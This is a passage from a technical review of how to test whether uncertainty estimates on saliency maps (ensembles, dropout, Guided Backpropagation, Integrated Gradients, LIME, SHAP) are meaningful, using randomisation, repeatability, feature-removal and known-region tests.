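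| Fall | The output no longer depends on the input | False fail | Change the input and see whether the logits move; in the label test, train to high accuracy |
| Rise in the weight test only | Near-exact posterior, or a network too small to memorise | Unclear | Train on a quarter of the data, then try a larger network |
| Rise in the label test only | Small new weights, one stochastic layer, or steeper gradients after memorising | Unclear | Repeat the weight test with shuffled weights, and compare the coefficients of variation |

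It makes sense to start with the checks that need no training, such as accuracy, the size of the mean map, logits and shuffled weights.

Steeper gradients are a realistic worry in the label test. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared fully connected networks that had all reached 100% training accuracy. They found that training on random labels made the class probabilities more sensitive to small changes in the input, as measured by the overall size of the gradients.

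When a model's output ignores its input, the result can be a pass in the 2018 test but a fail in the new one. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP gave constant maps on a fully randomised ResNet-50 because switching image patches on and off no longer affected the output. The paper assigns such maps a similarity of 0 to the originals, which counts as a complete change in the 2018 test. If every member of an ensemble behaved this way, all the LIME coefficients would be zero, so their standard deviation would also be zero and the combination would fail the new test.

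### The case of Guided Backpropagation

In the 2018 tests, Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. If a map hardly depends on the weights, networks with different weights will have similar maps, and explanation uncertainty will be low for a bad reason. Yet Guided Backpropagation passed half of its 2024 tests.

Part of the 2018 result came from a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report confirming in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The maps' insensitivity to later layers is real, however. Sixt and colleagues fed random signals backwards from the last layer of several networks, including a small one trained on CIFAR-10. With Guided Backpropagation and most other methods that alter the gradient rule, different random signals ended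 up pointing in almost the same direction.

The order of randomisation therefore matters a great deal. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, randomised single layers of VGG-16. Randomising the first layer made the Guided Backpropagation map blurry. Randomising a middle layer gave a sharp map that included much of the background, and randomising a late convolutional layer gave a sharp map without the background. Randomising only the dense layers at the end hardly changed the map. *Time to Focus* (2022) also found, on time series, that randomising the upper layers left the Guided Backpropagation map close to the original, while the rank correlation for other methods dropped by 0.5 or more. Input-first order starts with the layers that Guided Backpropagation depends on most.

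Network size also matters. Nie and colleagues prove that in a random convolutional network with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it explains. A filter is active only if it points somewhat towards the image patch it is applied to, so averaging many active filters cancels their random parts and leaves the patch. The plain gradient gives some of these filters positive weights and others negative weights, so the patch cancels too. Guided Backpropagation keeps the patch because it removes the negative weights.

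This has an awkward consequence for ensembles. Take one patch of $p$ equally bright pixels and $N$ random filters, with all weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the weights. Each filter contributes $c^2/(2\pi\sqrt{p})$ to a pixel's score on average, with a standard deviation of about $c^2/2$. Across separately drawn networks, the coefficient of variation is therefore about

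$$\pi\sqrt{\frac{p}{N}}.$$

| Random network | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| 8 inputs, 8 units | 3.1 |
| $3 \times 3$ patch, 64 filters | 1.2 |
| $3 \times 3$ patch, 256 filters | 0.6 |
| $3 \times 3$ patch, 1,024 filters | 0.3 |

(In a real convolutional network each pixel belongs to several overlapping patches, which should reduce the spread further.)

Wide random networks largely agree, because each one's map is a rough copy of the image. An ensemble of them could therefore fail the weight test even though they have learned nothing. The first row has the dimensions of the housing network's first layer, whose eight units are far too few to reproduce the input. Nie and colleagues saw the same contrast when a random convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat and a fully connected one with 4,096 units produced noise. The ensemble's pass on house prices is therefore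 weak evidence that an ensemble of large convolutional networks would pass on photographs.

The choice of score can also reverse the test's result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared saliency maps before and after full randomisation on 28 inputs. For the paper's own method, the cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that the maps barely changed. But the rank correlation was −0.163, and the top tenth of the two maps overlapped by 11%, about what is expected by chance. This can easily happen with smooth maps. For example, $(10, 11, 10, 11)$ and $(11, 10, 11, 10)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but opposite rankings.

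Order and network size seem to best explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps changed in 2024. Scoring matters at least as much for the passes on photographs, since SSIM counted any change in the uncertainty map. These factors don't explain why ensembles passed on house prices and DropConnect failed, because those runs used the same order, network and score. The more likely reason is that DropConnect covered only the last layer. Running both orders on a narrow and a wide convolutional network, and recording $\sigma$ directly, would distinguish between these explanations.

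Low uncertainty with Guided Backpropagation is suspect in any case. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Two networks might therefore classify the panda differently and still have nearly identical maps.

### Verdicts that depend on the task and the model

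A saliency method can also fail a randomisation test because the task is too easy to show a difference between the trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond to the digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit too. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method faithfully describes both networks.

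They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester explains, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the task with the effect of training. Their remedy is to build tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one has no reason to single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of half of the MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
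- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. A fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy.

On all three tasks, the trained networks' maps looked clearly different from the random networks' maps, for Guided Backpropagation as well as for the plain gradient. In the espresso example, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and from a pretrained network without fine-tuning covered both pictures.

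These results don't contradict Nie and colleagues. If Guided Backpropagation mostly shows which patches get through the convolutional layers, training those layers to ignore baboons would remove the baboon from the map. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is limited because they compared example pictures by eye, tested only two saliency methods, and did not examine shuffled labels. Still, one clear change in a map is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model.

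Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised two models from the output down: Inception for images, and a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $x - x'$. On images, including the factor almost doubled the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. On text, both versions changed as soon as one layer was randomised, and the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero.

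The same saliency method can look insensitive on images and sensitive on text, mostly because of how people display the maps. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and Integrated Gradients gives each number a score. Readers want one score per word, so Kokhlikyan and colleagues added the scores up, and positive and negative ones cancelled. A pixel has no such list, so the input's outline stays visible.

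For object detectors, which find and label several objects in a picture, scores on the randomisation test depended more on the network than on the saliency method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each on 15 images. They scored each combination of network and method on features of the maps such as changes in texture, giving higher scores for stronger reactions to randomisation.

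| Detector | Guided Backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated Gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided Backpropagation deletes negative signals at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so on that detector the method is the same as the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM between the trained and random maps. A tester who saw only the scores might have attributed these effects to Guided Backpropagation rather than to the detectors.

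Even so, the tests can reject a method for a particular purpose without ranking methods. Adebayo and colleagues argue that, for every saliency method, some changes to the model or data leave its maps unchanged. If one of those changes matters for a task, that is reason enough to reject the method for that task.

Binder and colleagues accept only this use of the test, and show that ranking methods by their scores can mislead. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, and measured how much the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation identified influential patches better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did, although it had done worse in the output-first randomisation test. Choosing the method with the best randomisation score would therefore have meant choosing one that did worse on this measure. The measure is also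 imperfect, because blurring patches makes the images unnatural.

Yona and Greenfeld use the same logic to conclude that if both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass once the task is suitable, the check may be too weak to help anyone choose between them. For explanation uncertainty, a confirmed fail is a reason not to rely on the tested combination to reveal that kind of damage in that network. A combination that passes remains a candidate, but it needs a new test for each new task or architecture.

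## Other tests to run alongside

A combination can pass both randomisation tests and still produce error bars whose order changes whenever they are recomputed. Both tests track average uncertainty after randomisation has spoiled the network. They don't show whether the uncertainty falls on the right features, or whether it is higher for poor explanations when the network is working normally. Other tests address these gaps, though several have their own weaknesses.

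### Repeating the uncertainty map

The cheapest check is to compute the uncertainty map again with new random seeds and compare. Schiller and colleagues did this for a small network trained on Wine Quality, a table with 11 chemical measurements per wine, using 100 test wines from each of five data splits. Their maps show variances, which rank the features in the same order as standard deviations. With dropout, the results were:

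| Measure | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SHAP (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between repeats | 0.979 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| Rank correlation between repeats | 0.967 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| Entropy of the map | 1.704 | 2.356 | 2.378 |

The entropy explains why the first two rows disagree. The LIME and SHAP maps have entropies close to $\log 11 \approx 2.398$, the value for a completely flat map of 11 features, so both methods gave every feature almost the same variance. Two nearly flat maps have a high cosine similarity, but tiny errors determine the order of their features. Explainer noise is the likely cause, and the variance split described earlier would confirm it.

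The average of such a map can be stable, so the combination may still pass a randomisation test. Ensembles with LIME passed on house prices, but that doesn't rule this problem out. A user who concludes that the score for income is less certain than the score for location could be mistaking noise for a real difference.

For an ensemble, a cheaper substitute for retraining is to split ten members into two groups of five and compare the two uncertainty maps.

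On MNIST, the rank correlation was 1.000 for all four saliency methods, but black pixels can inflate this figure. Only about a fifth of the pixels in a typical image contain ink. If all the black pixels have zero uncertainty in both maps, the rank correlation is about 0.98 even when the order of the inked pixels is random. It is better to compute the correlation over the inked pixels alone. Schiller and colleagues also suspect that their measure may not be sensitive enough for images.

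### Pushing one feature out of range

Schiller and colleagues use the word "conveyance" for whether added uncertainty reaches the right features. To test it, they moved one wine measurement at a time to four standard deviations above its average and checked whether that feature climbed in the uncertainty ranking. If it moves from rank $r$ to rank $r'$, where rank 1 is the most uncertain, its score is

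$$\frac{r - r'}{r}.$$

A feature that climbs from rank 8 to rank 2 scores 0.75, while one that falls from 2 to 8 scores −3. Because of this asymmetry, zero isn't the score of a random ranking. With 11 features, each pushed once, the formula gives the following averages (calculated here, not published):

| Where the pushed feature ends up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always first | 0.73 |
| At a random rank | −0.65 |
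| Always last | −2.02 |

With dropout, Integrated Gradients scored 0.719, SHAP −0.498 and LIME −2.012. This means the pushed feature nearly always ranked first with Integrated Gradients and nearly always last with LIME, while SHAP was close to random. LIME's result is odd, because a map that was only noisy should score near −0.65. Something in LIME or its settings must lower the variance for extreme values.

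The excellent score for Integrated Gradients may come partly from the way the method scales with the input. In a linear model with a zero baseline, the variance of feature $i$'s score across networks is $x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight. Moving a standardised feature from 1 to 4 multiplies this variance by 16, even though $\mathrm{Var}(w_i)$ is unchanged.

On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 random patches per image, and every combination had a negative score, between −0.14 and −0.44. A negative score normally means that the altered pixels became less uncertain, but the average can be negative even if most of them climb the uncertainty ranking. If two pixels swap ranks 50 and 400, the one that falls scores −7 and the one that climbs scores only 0.875. Inverting a white pixel also makes it black, which sets its Integrated Gradients attribution to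 zero. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the maps or the measure are at fault. The share of altered pixels that climb would be easier to interpret.

Their second conveyance measure compares the uncertainty map with a first-order formula for how dropout should spread through the explanation. The formula is similar to the one by Chiaburu and colleagues. On MNIST with Integrated Gradients, the cosine similarity was 0.548 for dropout and 0.992 for DropConnect. DropConnect covered only the last layer, where a linear approximation works better, so the gap may have little to do with the quality of the maps. On the wine data, the correlation between the two conveyance measures across inputs ranged from −0.11 to 0.09.

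### Removing features in order

Schiller and colleagues also ran Bley and colleagues' removal test (feature flipping), in which a smaller area under the curve is better. On the wine data with dropout, the area was 1.119 for Integrated Gradients, 1.209 for LIME and 1.219 for SHAP. SHAP's ranking was practically random from one run to the next, so it can serve as a baseline. Integrated Gradients gave a repeatable ranking, but its area was only 8% smaller than SHAP's. One reason for the small difference may be that replacing features creates unusual inputs, which can add uncertainty.

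The measures also rank the combinations differently. SHAP had the least repeatable ranking on the wine data but the best score for stability under small input changes. Which inputs are difficult also varies between combinations. For feature flipping, the rank correlation between the combinations' scores was 0.82 on the wine data and 0.04 on MNIST, and for most other measures it was below 0.5. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough, although they tested only two datasets.

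Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro removed pixels to judge both the mean map and the uncertainty map. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records the class score, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a noisy image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. For ensembles with Guided Backpropagation on CIFAR-10, some of the areas were:

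| Class | Insertion by mean | Insertion by $\sigma$ | Deletion by mean | Deletion by $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Frog | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Horse | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The uncertainty map finds influential pixels about as well as the mean map does. In at least eight of the ten classes, deleting pixels in order of $\sigma$ lowered the class score slightly faster than deleting them in order of the mean.

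This makes it hard to read the uncertainty map as showing which pixels' importance is in doubt. If a high $\sigma$ marked such pixels, deleting them first should do less damage than deleting the pixels that the networks agree on. The similar curves suggest that $\sigma$ is high mostly where the scores are high, as in the earlier dropout example, where $\sigma_i$ was proportional to the size of the weight.

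A rank correlation between $\sigma$ and the absolute mean, computed from the existing maps, would show how similarly the two maps rank pixels. A third curve, made by removing pixels in random order, would show whether either map does better than chance. The removal test can also be unreliable. On FER+, a dataset of faces labelled by emotion, the class score of the Flipout networks rose as supposedly important pixels were removed.

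Overlap could still be informative if it is larger for wrong predictions. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) found this in *VOICE* for a different kind of uncertainty map. They kept one network fixed, made maps of why it chose its class over each plausible alternative, and took the variance of those maps. On 500 ImageNet photographs, the overlap between VGG-16's GradCAM map and its uncertainty map was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. All five convolutional networks showed this pattern with all four saliency methods. On a Swin transformer, two of the four methods showed the reverse, although a stricter threshold restored the pattern for one of them. The same comparison would be easy to run with an ensemble's $\sigma$.

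### Signals with a known disturbance

Chen and colleagues used data with a known region that the saliency map should find. They simulated ten cycles of mains voltage and added disturbances such as a sag (a temporary drop) or a spike, so they knew which time points were abnormal. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise 15 types of disturbance and tested it on 7,500 signals. Their saliency method was occlusion, which hides a short stretch of the signal and records how much the class probability changes.

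To score a map, they selected as many of its highest points as there were disturbed time points. They divided the number of points in both sets by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. In eight of the 15 classes, the disturbance covered most of the signal and almost every method scored 0.997, so they also reported an average over the other seven.

On those seven, a single network scored 0.257 and the mean map of five networks scored 0.299, a gain of 0.042 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.049). The Laplace approximation (0.257) and dropout (0.252) did not improve on the single network.

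| Disturbance | Single network | Ensemble, mean map | Ensemble, coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive transient | 0.005 | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| Interruption | 0.112 | 0.105 | 0.332 |
| Notch | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Oscillatory transient | 0.654 | 0.601 | 0.053 |
| Sag | 0.291 | 0.364 | 0.398 |
| Spike | 0.106 | 0.123 | 0.027 |
| Swell | 0.618 | 0.773 | 0.115 |

Most of the gain came from swells, impulsive transients and sags, and the ensemble did worse on two classes. The result also depends on the score used. The share of the map's total score that fell inside the disturbance was 17% for the single network, 15% for the ensemble and 18% for dropout. Another study of such signals, *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), also found no benefit from averaging dropout maps. Its two localisation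 scores were 0.663 and 0.693 for the average map, against 0.670 and 0.694 for a single-map control.

The last column shows that disagreement between networks is sometimes concentrated on the disturbance, as with interruptions, and sometimes lies mostly elsewhere, as with swells. Neither pattern is necessarily a fault, since an uncertainty map isn't supposed to locate the disturbance. A more important test is whether the mean map misses the disturbance more often when $\sigma$ is high. Chen and colleagues don't report this, and they list external criteria for explanation uncertainty as future work. Data like theirs would suit the test well.

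A marked region is also only a proxy for the features that a network uses. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a faithful map scores low if the classifier relies on the surrounding context.

Chen and colleagues then distorted the signals slightly and recomputed the ensemble's maps. To measure how far the explanation distribution moved, they sorted the five networks' scores at each time point before and after, and averaged the differences. The results for the seven harder classes were:

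| Distortion | Correlation between mean maps | Movement of the distribution | Change in overlap with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise (30 dB) | 0.29 | 0.497 | −0.095 |
| Stronger noise (20 dB) | 0.11 | 0.562 | −0.104 |
| Amplitude up 5% | 0.66 | 0.115 | +0.004 |
| Amplitude down 5% | 0.70 | 0.090 | +0.020 |
| Shift of +4 time points, realigned | 0.82 | 0.007 | −0.019 |
| Shift of −4 time points, realigned | 0.82 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

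Even the weaker noise, with about 3% of the signal's amplitude, changed the maps drastically. A useful error bar should grow when this happens, but these figures don't show whether it did, because all five scores can move together without changing $\sigma$. Recording $\sigma$ before and after each distortion would show whether it grew and require no extra computation.

They also checked whether bands built from some maps contain new maps from the same method. A nominal 90% band from 20 dropout maps covered only 82% of new ones. Sampling theory predicts exactly this coverage for so few maps, but anyone who assumes the band covers 90% would be overconfident.

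### Whether uncertain predictions have worse explanations

For explanation uncertainty to work as a warning, explanations with large error bars should be worse than those with small ones in a normally functioning network. The closest evidence uses prediction uncertainty instead. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* measures an explanation's stability by adding noise to the input and comparing the order of the features before and after. A score of 1 means the order didn't change. The next table gives the average stability for all inputs and for the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty.

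| Dataset | Random forest with SHAP, all | Random forest with SHAP, least uncertain half | Dropout network with LIME, all | Dropout network with LIME, least uncertain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine Quality | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry Bean | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

Uncertainty helped on beans and rice but barely on wine, where stability fell slightly for the dropout network. The paper attributes this to noise in the wine ratings, which leaves the model similarly uncertain about most wines.

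Part of the effect in the table may come from mixing ten noise levels, because more noise both raises uncertainty and lowers stability. A separate experiment avoids this by sorting the inputs by uncertainty before adding any noise. Stability was still lowest in the most uncertain third on all three datasets.

The evidence on faithfulness is less clear. Replacing the top SHAP features with typical values changed the prediction more when the original uncertainty was low. But the paper measured this change in log-odds, which tend to be larger for confident predictions and so can fall further. Removing random features as a control would help separate this effect from a real difference in faithfulness. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which explanations of uncertain predictions gave more weight to meaningless columns added to the data.

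Zhu and colleagues correlated aleatoric uncertainty with the instability of SHAP explanations on ten small datasets. They discarded the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, expecting a stronger correlation among the rest. The correlation rose on eight datasets and stayed the same on two when they estimated uncertainty from nearest neighbours. It rose on four and fell on five when they used disagreement in a random forest, which is closer to the ensembles in the randomisation tests. For images, *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes saliency maps for brain scans that were concentrated on the tumour when the network was right and scattered when it was wrong. The wrong predictions also had high entropy, but the maps were compared only by eye.

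None of these studies tests $\sigma$ itself. A tester can do this by sorting ordinary test inputs by average $\sigma$, or by the coefficient of variation, and measuring how stable their explanations are. It also helps to sort the inputs by the variance of the predictions. If that identifies unstable explanations equally well, the error bars on the map add nothing as a warning, because the variance of the predictions gives the same warning with less computation.

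### An order of testing

The following order starts with the checks that need the least computing. The costs assume that the trained networks and their maps already exist.

| Test | Extra cost | Result that changes a randomisation verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between $\sigma$ and the absolute mean | None | If it is close to 1, a pass on $\sigma$ counts only if the coefficient of variation rises too |
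| Repeatability | A second set of maps | A rank correlation near zero overrules a pass for any use that compares features |
| Weight randomisation | Maps from randomised networks | – |
| Deletion, insertion and conveyance | Many passes through the networks | None on its own |
| Stability of explanations with low and high $\sigma$ | Maps for noisy copies of the inputs | No difference overrules a pass if the error bars are meant as a warning |
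| Data with a known relevant region | Building the data and training once | If $\sigma$ is no higher when the map misses the region, this overrules a pass as a warning |
| Shuffled labels | Many training runs | – |

The deletion and conveyance tests shouldn't override the result of a randomisation test, because a nearly random ranking did almost as well as a repeatable one in feature flipping, and multiplying by the input can produce a high conveyance score. Both tests are still useful for finding faults, such as LIME's strange result on the wine data.

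Good results on other tests can also outweigh a failure. If $\sigma$ reliably rises when the map misses a known region, failing the shuffled-label test matters little, since even exact Bayesian regression can fail it. But if a method fails weight randomisation and the checks in the earlier diagnostic table don't explain the failure, good results elsewhere don't outweigh it, because the other tests use only intact networks.
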